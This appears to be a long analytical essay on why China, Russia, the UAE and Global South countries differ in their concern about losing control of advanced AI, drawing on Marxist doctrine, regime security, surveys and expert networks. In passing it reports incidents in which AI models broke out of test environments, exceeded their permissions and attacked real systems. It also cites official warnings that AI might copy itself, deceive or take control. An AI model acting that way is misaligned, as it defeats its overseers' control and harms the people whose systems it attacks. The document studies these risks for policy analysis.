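Cecil Abungu, who coordinates the ILINA Program, an African research group on AI safety, has argued for years that developing countries should worry about the most capable AI systems in their own interest. In *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023) accept that there is "well-grounded concern" about AI that pursues goals contrary to human values, and ask whether the Global South can influence how the world governs it. In *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) give six reasons why these countries should try to do so.

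Most of the reasons Abungu and colleagues give concern what people would do with AI that works as intended. Rich countries could automate the work that they now send abroad to cheaper workers. Armed groups could get autonomous weapons from foreign sponsors, as they already get drones. Africa alone had more than 50 conflicts between non-state groups in 2017. Governments with weak courts could watch and silence their opponents more cheaply. Models trained mainly on Western data could push local cultures aside. Abungu and colleagues also treat the high trust in AI that surveys find in developing countries as a weakness, because a system can more easily manipulate people who trust it.

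The sixth reason is loss of control. Developers can't yet specify human intentions exactly, and the people who rate a model's answers sometimes reward bad behaviour by mistake. A very capable system could therefore learn the wrong goal, resist being switched off and gather resources, which could cause mass death or even human extinction. This danger is no greater in Nairobi than in San Francisco, but Abungu and colleagues see an added injustice in dying from a technology that other countries built mainly for their own benefit. They add that many communities in the Global South have traditions of caring for future generations, who would never exist if humanity died out.

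Abungu and colleagues argue that developing countries can't protect themselves by waiting, because people can get round a national ban on a foreign model with a virtual private network, and the data centres that run it may be beyond the government's reach. They therefore want governments to appoint expert groups on highly capable AI and form coalitions to press the leading companies and their home countries while the systems are still under development. A Hindustan Times opinion piece, *The door is open* (2026), similarly urges India to help shape global AI safety through its own legislation.

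Five of the six reasons rest on the region's own wars, courts and export industries, so they would stand even if nobody in Cambridge had ever worried about AI. A sceptic could still answer that these arguments are imports too. The AI safety community has clearly reached Kenya, since Abungu has been a doctoral student at Cambridge and an affiliate of its Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and one of his co-authors works at a governance institute in Oxford. But that objection, like the one about American companies, concerns where an argument came from.

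## China: state ideology about technology and progress

China's constitution commits the country to Marxism-Leninism, and Marxism includes a mostly hopeful account of how machines change societies. In the Melbourne and KPMG survey, 69% of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35% of Americans, according to The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* (2026). If the party's teaching produces this optimism, it may also make people less likely to fear losing control of AI.

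### Productive forces and history

Historical materialism, the Marxist theory of history, begins with the productive forces, which are the things a society uses to produce goods, such as workers' skills, tools, machines and raw materials. People use them under relations of production, which are arrangements of ownership and control such as serfdom or wage labour. In the 1859 preface to *A Contribution to the Critique of Political Economy*, Marx argues that each set of relations suits a certain level of the productive forces. When the forces outgrow the relations, the relations become "fetters", and a revolution eventually replaces them. Serfdom, for example, holds back factories because serfs tied to a lord's land can't move to town to work for wages. Law, politics and ideas change afterwards, so in this theory better machines ultimately move history forward.

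Marx expected socialist revolutions in industrial countries, but China's Communist Party took over a poor agrarian one. Its leaders later addressed this mismatch with the theory of the "initial stage of socialism", which gave the party a Marxist reason to develop the country quickly. As the Center for Strategic Translation's *A Deep Study in Implementing Xi Jinping Thought* explains, general secretary Zhao Ziyang argued in 1987 that China first had to create the wealth that later generations would share, and that this would take until at least 2050.

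### From Deng to Xi

During the Cultural Revolution of 1966 to 1976, Mao Zedong put class struggle first, schools and universities closed, and radicals persecuted scientists. Deng Xiaoping, who came to power in 1978, kept Marxism but put development of the productive forces ahead of class struggle. In *To Build Socialism We Must First Develop the Productive Forces* (1980), he called this development "the most fundamental revolution from the viewpoint of historical development".

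Marx had counted science and technology among the productive forces. Deng (1988), in *Science and Technology Constitute A Primary Productive Force*, thought this incomplete and called them "a primary productive force". He wanted more money for research and better pay for scientists. His main evidence was Japan, which had been only a little ahead of China in technology in the 1950s but became an economic power while China closed itself off for 20 years. He said that neglecting science for another 20 years would have consequences "dreadful to contemplate". Jiang Zemin, the next leader, repeated the claim in his 1992 report to the 14th Party Congress.

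Xi Jinping's version of this ideology is "new quality productive forces", a phrase he first used in September 2023, according to Xinhua's *Xictionary* (2024). It means growth that comes from innovation rather than from adding more workers, factories and roads. In *Advancing New Quality Productive Forces Is Essential and a Key Priority*, Xi (2024) calls productive forces "the final cause of all social and political changes" and says the relations of production must keep up with them. To achieve this, he proposes reforming markets, research institutes and the training of scientists so that nothing holds new technology back.

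Xi did change the doctrine in one respect. Deng's 1992 slogan, "development is the fixed principle", had put growth above everything else, but in 2014 Xi began telling officials to "integrate development and security". For years the phrase appeared mainly in security documents. A five-year plan first gave it its own section in 2021. Chen Wenqing, then head of China's main intelligence agency, compared development and security to the two wheels of a cart. The Center for Strategic Translation notes that the change gave security officials like Chen more influence over economic planning.

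The party's 2022 training manual on national security mostly treats the formula as another reason to build more technology at home. According to the Center for Strategic Translation's *Uphold the Integration of Development and Security*, the manual presents advanced innovation as a matter of survival because foreign powers could cut off the technology that Chinese firms depend on. A government that ranks security with growth could also use the formula to justify slowing down a dangerous technology. Theorists have since worked the pairing into Marxist philosophy. For example, Ma and Zhang's *Promoting Benign Interaction Between High-Quality Development and High-Level Security* derives it from dialectical materialism.

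### Blaming the owner, not the machine

Marx blamed the harm machines did to workers on how capitalists used them, not on the machines themselves. *Capital Volume One* describes English hand-loom weavers starving over several decades as power looms spread. Marx wrote that workers needed time and experience to distinguish machinery from "its employment by capital", and to attack that use instead of the machines. He argued that a machine that could shorten the working day lengthens it when the owner wants more profit.

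Marx also mocked economists who used this distinction as an excuse. He compared them to Bill Sikes, the murderer in *Oliver Twist*, telling a jury that the knife was to blame for a cut throat and asking whether the jurors would abolish knives. Marx wanted to keep the machines but change who owned them.

Applied to AI, the doctrine predicts that Chinese officials will trace harm to the people who own and use AI, and so will worry about unemployment, inequality and monopoly. Their remedies would change how AI is owned and used but leave the technology alone. They would treat a slowdown as a danger in itself, since a country that neglects its productive forces stays poor and weak. They would say little about loss of control, because a machine that escapes its owner's control would be just as dangerous under a different owner.

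Marxism does have a vocabulary for the last fear, however. Alienation, in Marx's sense, means that things people have made come to rule them. In the factory, he wrote, it is "the instruments of labour that employ the workman". Lan's *Historical Materialist Reflections on the Development of Artificial Intelligence*, a Chinese article from March 2026, cites a passage by Marx and Engels that sounds even more like a warning about runaway AI. It describes our own product as a power above us, "eluding our control, thwarting our expectations, and bringing to naught our calculations".

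Marx and Engels were describing how people who work together under the division of labour create social forces that none of them controls. Lan applies the passage to technology but attributes the problem to private property. Lan argues that companies under capitalism use AI to watch and exploit workers, while public ownership and state supervision of capital keep AI serving the people. Lan also calls AI "essentially simulated intelligence" that cannot truly understand needs, sees "no need for excessive worry", and compares holding back to refusing to eat for fear of choking.

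This reassurance doesn't cover loss of control. Public ownership might stop a company from using AI against its employees, but it wouldn't stop a state laboratory's model from ignoring instructions. A system can also cause harm without understanding human needs, as the 2026 break-ins by Anthropic's models showed. Lan does recommend strengthening "our ability to control AI", so a Marxist can evidently favour work on the problem while expecting a good outcome.

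### The AI+ plan

China's cabinet, the State Council (2025), issued its "AI+" plan in August 2025. The plan is the clearest official test of these predictions. In its first sentence, the council promises "revolutionary leaps for productive forces" and profound changes in the relations of production. The council's target for adoption of smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) is more than 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Officials must also use propaganda to build a social consensus behind the plan.

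Security is the last of the plan's 14 numbered items, and it covers hallucinations, biased algorithms and black-box effects, in which nobody can tell how a model reached its answer. Elsewhere the plan tells officials to use AI to assess risks to employment and to steer innovation towards fields that create jobs. It never mentions AI escaping human control. It says AI should be "safe, reliable, and controllable", but Chinese leaders use "controllable" loosely. Xi's speech on productive forces applied it to industrial supply chains, where the worry is dependence on foreigners.

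The state's response to the threat to jobs also fits Marxist doctrine. In 2024 taxi drivers in Wuhan protested against driverless taxis run by the technology company Baidu, writing that street-hailed taxis were "on the brink of extinction". openDemocracy's *Understanding China's pragmatic AI optimism* reports that the protests failed to stop the spread of driverless cars, and that in 2025 labour arbitration authorities ruled that companies must retrain or reassign workers before replacing them with AI. A Marxist would recommend keeping the technology and changing employers' duties, but a European social democrat might too, so this is weak evidence that Marxism was the reason.

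Chinese officials have since expressed more worry about AI. The New York Times reported in March 2026 that Xi had warned party leaders not to let AI "spiral out of control". The newspaper mentions the remark alongside official concern about jobs, mental health and the party's grip on power, so Xi may not have meant AI systems that resist their operators.

### Growth, humiliation and layoffs

The Chinese public could be optimistic about AI without having absorbed any Marxism, because many people have watched technology improve their lives and might reasonably expect AI to do the same. China had no high-speed railway in 2003 and about 50,000 km of it in 2025, several times as much as the European Union. The New York Times quotes the writer Afra Wang, whose grandmother once walked five hours to buy a clock and now has delivery drones flying over her apartment.

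The history of national humiliation leads to a similar conclusion. Chinese schools teach that the Qing dynasty missed the industrial revolution, and that European powers and then Japan defeated it. Children learn a saying adapted from Stalin, that those who fall behind get beaten. The idea is older than Chinese communism. Kang Youwei, a reformer who fled into exile in 1898, decided after travelling through Europe and America that a country's strength depended on its material power. The Ideas Letter's *Shooting the Suns* quotes him as writing that Europe's strength and China's weakness had "nothing to do with philosophy". Kang reached much the same policy as Deng without Marx, and Deng's comparison with Japan owes at least as much to this nationalist argument as to historical materialism. The doctrine may be partly a Marxist way of stating a lesson that Chinese leaders would have drawn anyway.

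An essay in Asterisk argues that some of what pollsters record as enthusiasm is fear. In the late 1990s the government let failing state enterprises shrink or close, and more than 24 million workers had lost their jobs by the end of 1999. In one industrial district of Shenyang, in the northeast, half of the 300,000 workers were laid off. Their work units had also provided housing, medical care and schools, so they lost more than their wages. Meanwhile the south coast was getting rich, and many people concluded that those left behind had only themselves to blame.

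The anthropologist Xiang Biao calls the resulting attitude a "last bus" mentality, the belief that anyone who misses the current opportunity will be left out for good. People once saw learning English this way, and later coding. In 2023 more than 250,000 people paid for elementary AI courses, and in 2026 thousands queued outside technology companies to have engineers install the AI agent OpenClaw, despite official warnings about its security. A person in that queue would probably tell a pollster that AI is beneficial. Asterisk points out that the usual questions about benefits, trust and acceptance can't distinguish someone who welcomes AI from someone who sees no choice but to accept it.

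The essay offers little direct evidence that memories of the layoffs shape survey answers about AI today. Pollsters could test this by comparing the northeast, which suffered most, with the south coast, which prospered. Even if the essay is right, it is about fear of falling behind other people, and someone who rushes to install an agent out of that fear may never have wondered whether the agent could escape human control.

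People may also keep their doubts to themselves. The New York Times reports that censors have removed posts about autonomous driving crashes, and that state media have likened taxi drivers' worries to those of the Luddites. China also bans independent trade unions, which are among the loudest critics of AI in the West. Censorship can hide pessimism from pollsters, but it can also reduce that pessimism, since people who never read about accidents have less reason to worry.

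### What students in Beijing think

Most surveys that include China ask about AI in general. A survey by Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, is more useful for the question of control. In April 2024, they questioned 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities, the country's two most prestigious. The table gives the share of students who agreed or disagreed with six statements.

| Statement | Agree | Disagree | Neutral or unsure |
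|---|---|---|---|
| The Chinese government should regulate AI | 85% | 6% | 9% |
| AI will do more good than harm for society | 80% | 7% | 12% |
| AI will one day be more intelligent than humans | 50% | 33% | 18% |
| Large-scale AI development should pause worldwide for at least six months | 35% | 43% | 21% |
| AI will be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States | 26% | 61% | 14% |
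| AI could eventually threaten the human race | 17% | 64% | 19% |

Americans had seemed much more afraid a year earlier. In a 2023 YouGov poll with similar wording, 44% thought AI was very or somewhat likely to cause human extinction. But Rethink Priorities, another research group, got lower estimates when it asked Americans about extinction within a fixed number of years. When it asked them to rank possible causes of extinction, they put AI last, as the Chinese students did. The two countries differ more clearly on a pause, which 51% of Americans supported in Rethink Priorities' poll. That question mentioned an open letter in which technology leaders called for a pause, which may have raised support.

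The students' answers only partly fit the doctrine. Chinese undergraduates take compulsory classes in Marxism, so they should have been receptive to the idea that technology is progress and delay is dangerous. Most of them did expect AI to do more good than harm. Yet about a third supported a worldwide pause, a large share for a policy that is self-defeating under the doctrine. When they ranked the risks of AI, they most often put surveillance and loss of privacy first, followed by existential risk. Wealth inequality, which a Marxist would presumably rank near the top, came fourth.

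Few students believed AI could threaten humanity, yet existential risk ranked high among their concerns. These findings are compatible, because a person can find an unlikely disaster the most worrying one on a list if it would be much worse than the others.

Corvino and Li warn that these students can't represent the whole country. The survey was anonymous, but students gave their WeChat IDs to receive payment, which may have made some of them careful about their answers. Support for regulation and for cooperation with the United States matches government policy, so those answers are the most suspect. But students chose surveillance as the worst risk more often than any other, and that is not a politically safe answer in China.

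### Doubts in print

Chinese experts also publish doubts about AI, sometimes in state media. *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism* (Fu, 2025) collects many examples. Tan Tieniu of the Chinese Academy of Sciences warned that provinces rushing into AI could end up with overcapacity and bad debts. The labour economist Cai Fang said that the benefits of technological progress do not trickle down to employment. In July 2025, Xi asked whether every province really needed to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles.

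These critics mostly judge AI by the doctrine's own standard, complaining that it may not develop the productive forces as promised. Sun Weimin, chief engineer of the agency that regulates the internet in China, said that large models were still some way from being real "production tools", and a Peking University economist observed that heavy investment in AI had not raised productivity across the economy. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua who spoke of "existential risks", is one of the few in Fu's collection to worry that AI might be too powerful.

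Since such criticism gets into print, censorship can't be the whole reason for China's optimism. People who, like these critics, think language models are overrated have little reason to fear that one will escape, which may explain low concern about loss of control without reference to Marxism.

### The same optimism without the doctrine

A public evidently doesn't need Marxism to be hopeful about AI. Vietnam, like China, has a ruling Marxist-Leninist party, and only Nigerians were more optimistic than the Vietnamese in Public First's 2026 poll. But that result doesn't support the ideological explanation, because Brazilians were also near the top, and neither Nigeria nor Brazil has a Marxist-Leninist government. Indonesians are also unusually excited about AI, and their country has banned communism since 1966.

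Rapid growth is not necessary for optimism about AI either. Incomes in China and Vietnam rose quickly for decades, but in Nigeria and Brazil they have hardly grown over the past ten years. Hope that AI will help a country catch up fits all of these publics better. But each could be optimistic for a different reason, so the comparison can't rule out some effect of the doctrine within China. Pollsters could look for such an effect by comparing party members with other Chinese people of the same age and education, but members also have more reason to give the approved answer.

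Officials, by contrast, study the doctrine and have to write in its terms, which helps to explain why the AI+ plan reads as it does. The doctrine is less useful for explaining changes in policy, because its theory of history has stayed the same while policy has shifted. A July 2025 paper from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, finds that since 2017 Chinese AI policy has moved back and forth between control and growth, depending on the state of the economy and on how far behind in technology the leaders believed China to be.

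Official attention to loss of control has also grown under this doctrine. In August 2024, Carnegie described a significant shift over the previous two years in how China's AI community discussed safety, including the possibility of catastrophe. Chinese standards bodies issued their advice on human control in September 2025. The doctrine that productive forces drive history stayed in place throughout, so it can't have caused these changes. It didn't prevent them either, and the pairing of development with security may have made the subject easier to raise. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes how leading Chinese AI experts created a counterpart to the British and American safety institutes and named it the China AI Safety and Development Association.

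## China: party control and the belief that AI can be kept under control

The Chinese Communist Party treats challenges to its rule as the gravest danger the country faces. According to the regime-security explanation, its officials therefore judge AI mainly by whether it strengthens or weakens that rule. This concern is at least as old as the party's doctrine about technology, so it may better explain which dangers officials notice than when they notice them. The same concern could make officials either calm or alarmed about AI that doesn't follow instructions.

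### Confidence and fear

One reason Chinese officials may be less worried about advanced AI is the party's power over companies. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes a crackdown on technology firms between 2020 and 2022. Regulators stopped the stock market launch of the payments company Ant Group at the last moment, fined Alibaba $2.8 billion, and investigated the ride-hailing company Didi immediately after it listed in the United States. State entities also took seats on some companies' boards. Officials with this much power may assume that they could order a firm to switch off a dangerous model. But such an order would not help after a loss of control, because the firm could not switch the model off either.

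Officials are also used to AI serving their purposes. *Geopolitics* (2025), an analysis of China's industrial and AI plans, finds that the plans tie AI to centralised control and social stability. Officials who use facial recognition to monitor a city, for example, mostly see AI work as they intend.

The party might find advanced AI alarming because an AI with its own goals would be an independent centre of power, which the party does not tolerate. Even the army answers to the party rather than the state. Weng (2025), in *从二阶防控到四阶规避*, a paper from the school that trains senior party officials, uses the Chernobyl nuclear accident as a metaphor for an AI disaster and recommends planning for the worst case. The comparison is uncomfortable for a communist party because Mikhail Gorbachev later wrote that Chernobyl was perhaps the real cause of the Soviet Union's collapse.

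Stagnation also threatens the party, which bases much of its claim to rule on prosperity. Economic growth fell to 3.1% in 2022, and youth unemployment reached 21.3% in June 2023. Singer and Sheehan report that in this period China's leaders gave up some control over AI so that Chinese companies could catch up with American ones. Concern for the regime can therefore lead to either tighter or looser rules.

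Officials who are calm about AI because they trust their control over companies would probably regulate what companies offer to the public, while officials who are alarmed by AI itself would probably also want rules for models still in the lab.

### One word for safety and security

Chinese documents are hard to sort in this way because the word *anquan* means both safety, as in food safety, and security, as in the Ministry of State Security. Britain's change from an AI Safety Institute to an AI Security Institute is difficult to express in Chinese, because both words are usually translated as *anquan*. In *生成式AI加速演进,新挑战怎么防*, an article for the newspaper Global Times, Ma (2026) lists both "ideological infiltration" and defects in the models among the new *anquan* challenges of generative AI.

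Xi Jinping's general doctrine on national security puts the state first by making political security the foundation of all the other kinds. The Chinese word *anquan*, which means both "safety" and "security", makes it easy to combine the two subjects but doesn't require putting the state first. Many languages have a word with both meanings, including Russian (*bezopasnost*) and German (*Sicherheit*), and German officials don't treat political content as the main danger from AI.

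The word *kekong*, "controllable", leaves open who is in control. The table gives some common phrases.

| Chinese phrase | Translation | Example | Who should be in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| *zizhu kekong* | independent and controllable | Xi on chips and basic software, April 2025 | China, not its foreign suppliers |
| *zhengzhi anquan* | political security | State security minister on AI-made rumours, September 2026 | The party |
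| *renlei kongzhi zhi xia* | under human control | Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | People |
| *shikong* | out of control | People's Daily on OpenAI's models, August 2026 | People, who have lost it |
| *anquan, kekao, kekong* | safe, reliable and controllable | Xi on AI in general, April 2025 | Not specified |

A single text can contain several of these meanings. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *全球人工智能治理倡议* (2023), the initiative in the table, asks developers to keep AI under human control. It also opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in other countries' social systems, which in China's case includes party rule.

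### From forbidden content to runaway machines

China's rules on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, impose party control. They forbid content that incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system. Companies whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. In Arcesati and Creemers's *Chinese Assessments of AI*, Creemers traces the leadership's worry about public opinion back to at least 1989, the year of the Tiananmen protests, and describes undesirable content as a threat to "regime integrity".

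A technical standard of February 2024 shows how this control works in practice. A company has to collect at least 500 questions that its model should refuse to answer, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. To stop companies from making models that refuse everything, the standard also says that a model may refuse no more than 5% of the questions it should answer. The standards committee also tells companies to be careful with AI that may be able to deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, but it sets no test for these abilities.

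The 2023 rules also exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the Chinese public, so a model could escape from a laboratory without ever being subject to them. This exemption would fit with officials trusting their power over companies, but also with their not having thought about escape at all.

By September 2024, Chinese officials had considered the risk of losing control of AI. That month, a standards committee under the Cyberspace Administration published the AI Safety Governance Framework, which warns that AI might in future gather outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try to take control from humans. The framework lists this among the ethical risks. It also covers threats to the party's control, from "cognitive warfare" (attempts to influence what a population believes), and to China's control, from foreign export restrictions that could cut off chips and software.

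Version 2.0 of the framework, from September 2025, gives loss of control more prominence by making its prevention a basic principle. It adds the possibility that AI's intelligence might suddenly jump beyond what anyone expected, and it also advises keeping final decisions in human hands. This version fits the case for alarm better than the 2023 rules do, but companies can ignore both versions of the framework, while a company that breaks the content rules can lose its right to offer the service.

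Xi's own remarks are less specific. In April 2025 he led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the party's top leadership body. Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025) reports that he called for self-reliance and for development in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". He used "controllable" once about chips and software, clearly meaning free from foreign pressure, and once about AI in general, without saying who should control it. He also spoke of unprecedented risks without naming them. Zhang's commentary on the session, *如何牢牢掌握AI治理主动权*, lists risks ranging from biased algorithms and lost jobs to technology getting out of control. Loss of control is a possible but not a necessary reading of Xi's remarks.

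At the same session Xi called for systems to monitor AI, warn of risks and respond to emergencies. Two months earlier the government had published a revised national emergency plan that listed AI security incidents along with dangers such as cyberattacks and epidemics. Such plans are more useful for accidents that people can contain, such as a faulty model in a power grid, than for a system that nobody can stop. Officials who rely on them presumably expect that people will be able to stop a dangerous system.

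Xi was clearer at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026. *Xi Offers Four Observations on AI Development, Governance* (Qi, 2026) reports that he stressed that AI must always be under human control and, in the same passage, urged countries not to overstretch the concept of national security. The second point was a complaint about American export controls, and it seems at odds with the article that his minister of state security published two months later.

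### The state security minister's six risks

Chen Yixin, the minister, runs China's main intelligence agency. His article appeared on 13 September 2026 in the journal of the Cyberspace Administration. Caixin's *国安部长陈一新撰文谈人工智能治理* (2026) gives its title, which translates roughly as "Build a strong security barrier for AI on all fronts and promote its healthy and orderly development". JRJ's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026) reproduces his list of risks:

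1. Hostile forces use deepfakes, generated text and automated accounts to spread political rumours, which threatens the political system and its ideology.
2. New models such as Anthropic's Mythos make it cheap to find software flaws and attack important infrastructure.
3. Foreign spies collect data with AI, and careless Chinese users give data away to foreign AI products.
4. Countries that lead in AI use export controls and closed systems to hold others back.
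5. Opaque algorithms, poisoned data and automated decisions disrupt society faster than the law can adapt.
6. AI changes warfare, as it did in the conflict between Iran, the United States and Israel.

AI escaping human control is not among the six. The closest is the fifth, where Chen mentions that it is hard to say who is responsible for an automated decision. He also discusses OpenClaw, the AI agent that thousands of Chinese people had queued to install, but he worried that somebody else could take over the user's device, not that the agent could act on its own.

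Chen must have known about the subject when he left it out. Five weeks earlier, the party's newspaper had published *驾驭好人工智能这匹千里马* (Meng, 2026), a commentary on an incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated test environment and into another company's systems. Meng used the word *shikong*, "out of control", and concluded that AI must always remain under human control.

His ministry's view had also changed little in three years. Liu's *From AI to to data leaks, cyber dangers threaten China's infrastructure* summarises a 2023 article by Chen about cyberattacks, data leaks, disinformation and AI-driven cognitive warfare. AI agents barely existed then. By 2026 they had broken into real systems, and the minister's list of dangers had grown, but it still didn't include agents as a danger in their own right.

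This is good evidence for the part of the regime-security explanation that concerns political content, which Chen put first. But it also fits a narrower explanation, that an intelligence service looks for enemies. Trivium China's *China’s spy chief lays out threat landscape* (2026) reports that in an earlier article on threats to China in general, from April 2026, Chen named subversion, foreign coercion, separatism, terrorism, espionage and the technology contest between great powers. All of these have a human opponent behind them, unlike a model that breaks into a hospital's computers to finish a task. An intelligence agency may have no obvious category for such a model.

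Hu Naying works at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under China's industry ministry. In Xinhua's *AI越界警示* (October 2026), she writes that safety measures have fallen behind what models can do, but that the recent incidents don't prove that AI is generally out of control or conscious. Her institute repeated some of the tests and found that certain frontier models exceeded their permissions and attacked real systems.

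Hu proposes safeguards against AI systems that disobey. She points out that telling a model not to go online is no substitute for cutting its connection. She wants independent tests before highly autonomous models are released, and ways to stop a task and withdraw a model's permissions. She also wants risk management to begin during research and testing, though she acknowledges that China's methods for assessing models at that stage still need work. A government that feared AI itself would have started with that stage. China may be moving in that direction, since Meng reports that officials have ordered a mandatory national standard on the safety of AI agents. If the standard made companies test whether people can stop an agent, it would be China's first costly measure against something close to loss of control.

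### Russia and the United Arab Emirates

If authoritarian rule produced a particular attitude to runaway AI, other authoritarian governments should share it. Russia's rulers are at least as concerned about their power as China's are. President Vladimir Putin told schoolchildren in 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world. Since then he has complained that Western models neglect Russian culture and warned against depending on foreign AI, worries close to Chen's.

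Russian officials have said less about AI escaping control, and when they do discuss it, they tend to favor state control. In 2021 leading Russian companies signed a government-backed code of ethics for AI. The signatories agreed that the state should control the use of "strong" AI, meaning AI as versatile as a human mind, and that they would help prevent threats from it. Russian diplomats argue that each country should decide for itself how humans control autonomous weapons. In December 2023, Russia was one of four countries to vote against a United Nations resolution on such weapons.

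Putin has acknowledged the wider danger. In a February 2024 interview with Tucker Carlson, he compared uncontrolled AI to nuclear weapons and said that countries would reach an international agreement once they felt the threat. But at the end of 2025, Russia had no general AI law and no law on frontier models. It also has no frontier laboratory, so its leaders would have reason to put off an international agreement even if they felt secure.

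Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the brother and national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates' president, chairs both G42, the country's main AI company, and the council that directs AI policy in Abu Dhabi. This puts the ruling family in very close contact with the people who would have to switch a model off.

The Emirati government seems confident. Omar Al Olama, its AI minister, often warns against excessive rules by recalling that the Ottoman Empire restricted the printing press and fell behind. In 2025 the government announced that an AI system would join the cabinet as a non-voting adviser. The government also polices content, and that same year it banned the use of AI to depict national symbols or public figures without permission.

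The United Arab Emirates signed the Bletchley declaration, which mentions problems of control. The Emirati company G42 joined an international set of voluntary safety commitments in 2024 and published a safety framework the following year that lists biological weapons and hacking as the first dangers to monitor. Neither Russia nor any Russian company did anything similar. The Emirates had a practical reason to look responsible, because they needed American permission to buy advanced chips.

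The governments of China, Russia and the Emirates all restrict political content and want their own country, or their own family, to have power over AI. They differ on loss of control, which China's standards bodies discuss at length, Russian officials rarely mention, and the Emirates mention mainly in agreements with foreigners. Regime security can explain the similarities, but the differences fit other explanations better, such as whether a country builds advanced models and how much it needs from the United States. People in less democratic countries tend to accept AI more readily, but this doesn't predict how their officials talk about losing control of it.

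### What silence means

In all three countries, people may say little about a danger because they aren't worried or because they don't dare to. Suppose that a share w of a country's AI experts worry about loss of control, that a share s of the worried are willing to publish, and that a share r of the unworried repeat the worry when it becomes the official line. Then

share who publish a warning = w × s + (1 − w) × r

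Suppose 30% of Chinese experts worry about losing control of AI, but only a fifth of them dare to publish their concerns, and nobody else mentions the subject. Warnings will then come from 6% of experts. If the country's leader declares that AI must stay under human control, four-fifths of the worried experts might feel free to publish, and a tenth of the others might repeat the leader's words. Warnings would then come from 31% of experts, an increase of about fivefold, without anyone changing their mind. This could partly explain the growth in Chinese writing about loss of control since 2024.

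Censorship doesn't affect all subjects equally. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts, three political scientists, found in 2013 that Chinese censors mostly deleted posts that might bring people together in protest, and often left criticism of the government alone. Drivers in Wuhan have protested against driverless taxis, but nobody in China has protested about AI models that might copy themselves. Censorship is therefore more likely to explain silence about job losses than silence about runaway AI.

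The press discusses control of AI, so it would be hard to argue that the party has forbidden the topic. In July 2026, the business magazine Caixin ran an article on the paradox of one-click shutdown for AI. In September, an editorial in the financial newspaper Yicai, *一财社论：科学释义AI安全，守护AI生态健康发展* (2026), called avoiding loss of control an "open-ended" topic. In December, People's Daily's *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系* (2026) described "secure and controllable" AI as an important precondition for high-quality development.

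Embarrassing Chinese companies may still be forbidden. Meng names OpenAI as the company whose models got out of control. Meng also says that engineers at the company those models attacked used a Chinese model to investigate the break-in, after several American-style closed models had refused to help. But Hu doesn't name the models that attacked real systems in her institute's tests, or say which country they came from. If some were Chinese, officials in Beijing may know more about the danger from Chinese models than Chinese newspapers are allowed to print.

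## Chinese scientists and the spread of concern across borders

The Chinese Communist Party's wish to stay in power didn't change between 2023 and 2024, but Chinese officials began to write about losing control of AI. One possible reason is that Chinese scientists, some of whom had been signing warnings with Western colleagues, raised the subject with officials.

### When experts influence governments

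Haas (1992) defines an epistemic community as a network of experts who may come from different disciplines but share values, beliefs about what causes a problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy goal. Not every network of experts that advises officials meets this definition.

Haas expects these networks to matter most when officials are uncertain, as British politicians were about AI. But he thinks the distribution of power within and between countries limits how far governments follow their advice.

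### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to defend their whole territories against nuclear missiles. Such defences can speed up an arms race. If each side has 1,000 missiles and one side learns to shoot down 500, the other can restore its threat by building 500 more. Defences also make a crisis more dangerous. They work best against the few missiles that would survive a surprise attack, so both sides have a reason to attack first.

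Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, traces this reasoning to a community of American experts. Their government made it the basis for negotiations, and it spread to the Soviet Union. Matthew Evangelista, another political scientist, gives more credit to private contacts, above all the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both blocs had met since 1957. His argument has roughly four steps:

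1. Experts in one country agree about a danger. American scientists concluded that missile defences would make nuclear war more likely.
2. They persuade foreign colleagues at repeated meetings. The head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation was deeply sceptical in January 1964 but more sympathetic later that year.
3. Those colleagues have access to leaders, or find a patron who does. Several Soviet scientists had personal connections to the leadership.
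4. Leaders have a reason of their own to act. Leonid Brezhnev already wanted an arms control success.

*The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile* checks this argument and finds strong evidence that Soviet scientists changed their minds. The evidence that their leaders listened is weaker, because the Soviet government kept its deliberations secret. The leaders may also have concluded that missile defences didn't work, in which case they had little to lose by giving them up. The essay gives roughly even odds that they were ready to sign a treaty regardless of what the scientists said.

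Participants were more certain that the scientists' meetings had influenced policy. Evangelista (2023), in *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War*, quotes a Soviet assessment from 1972 that credits Pugwash proposals with helping to produce several treaties, including this one. According to Physics Today's *Gorbachev's unofficial arms-control advisers*, a committee of Soviet scientists later recalled how American physicists had convinced senior Soviet physicists that defences were futile. But people who attend such meetings have a reason to think them important. Physics Today's *Unarmed Forces*, a review of Evangelista's book, says both governments tended to dismiss the scientists as amateurs.

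The wider research may also exaggerate the influence of experts. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, observes that most of this research looks at scientists and single cases. Researchers who study a single case are likely to choose a famous success.

### Joint warnings about AI

Andrew Yao has the kind of standing in China that the leading Soviet physicists had in Moscow. He spent 30 years at American universities, won the Turing Award, and returned in 2004 to Tsinghua University, where he created an elite computer science course. Xi Jinping has publicly praised his work. Sheehan reports in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* (2024) that Yao began mentioning AI safety in talks around 2020, and did so more often and more urgently from 2023. At a Shanghai conference in 2024, he said that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated".

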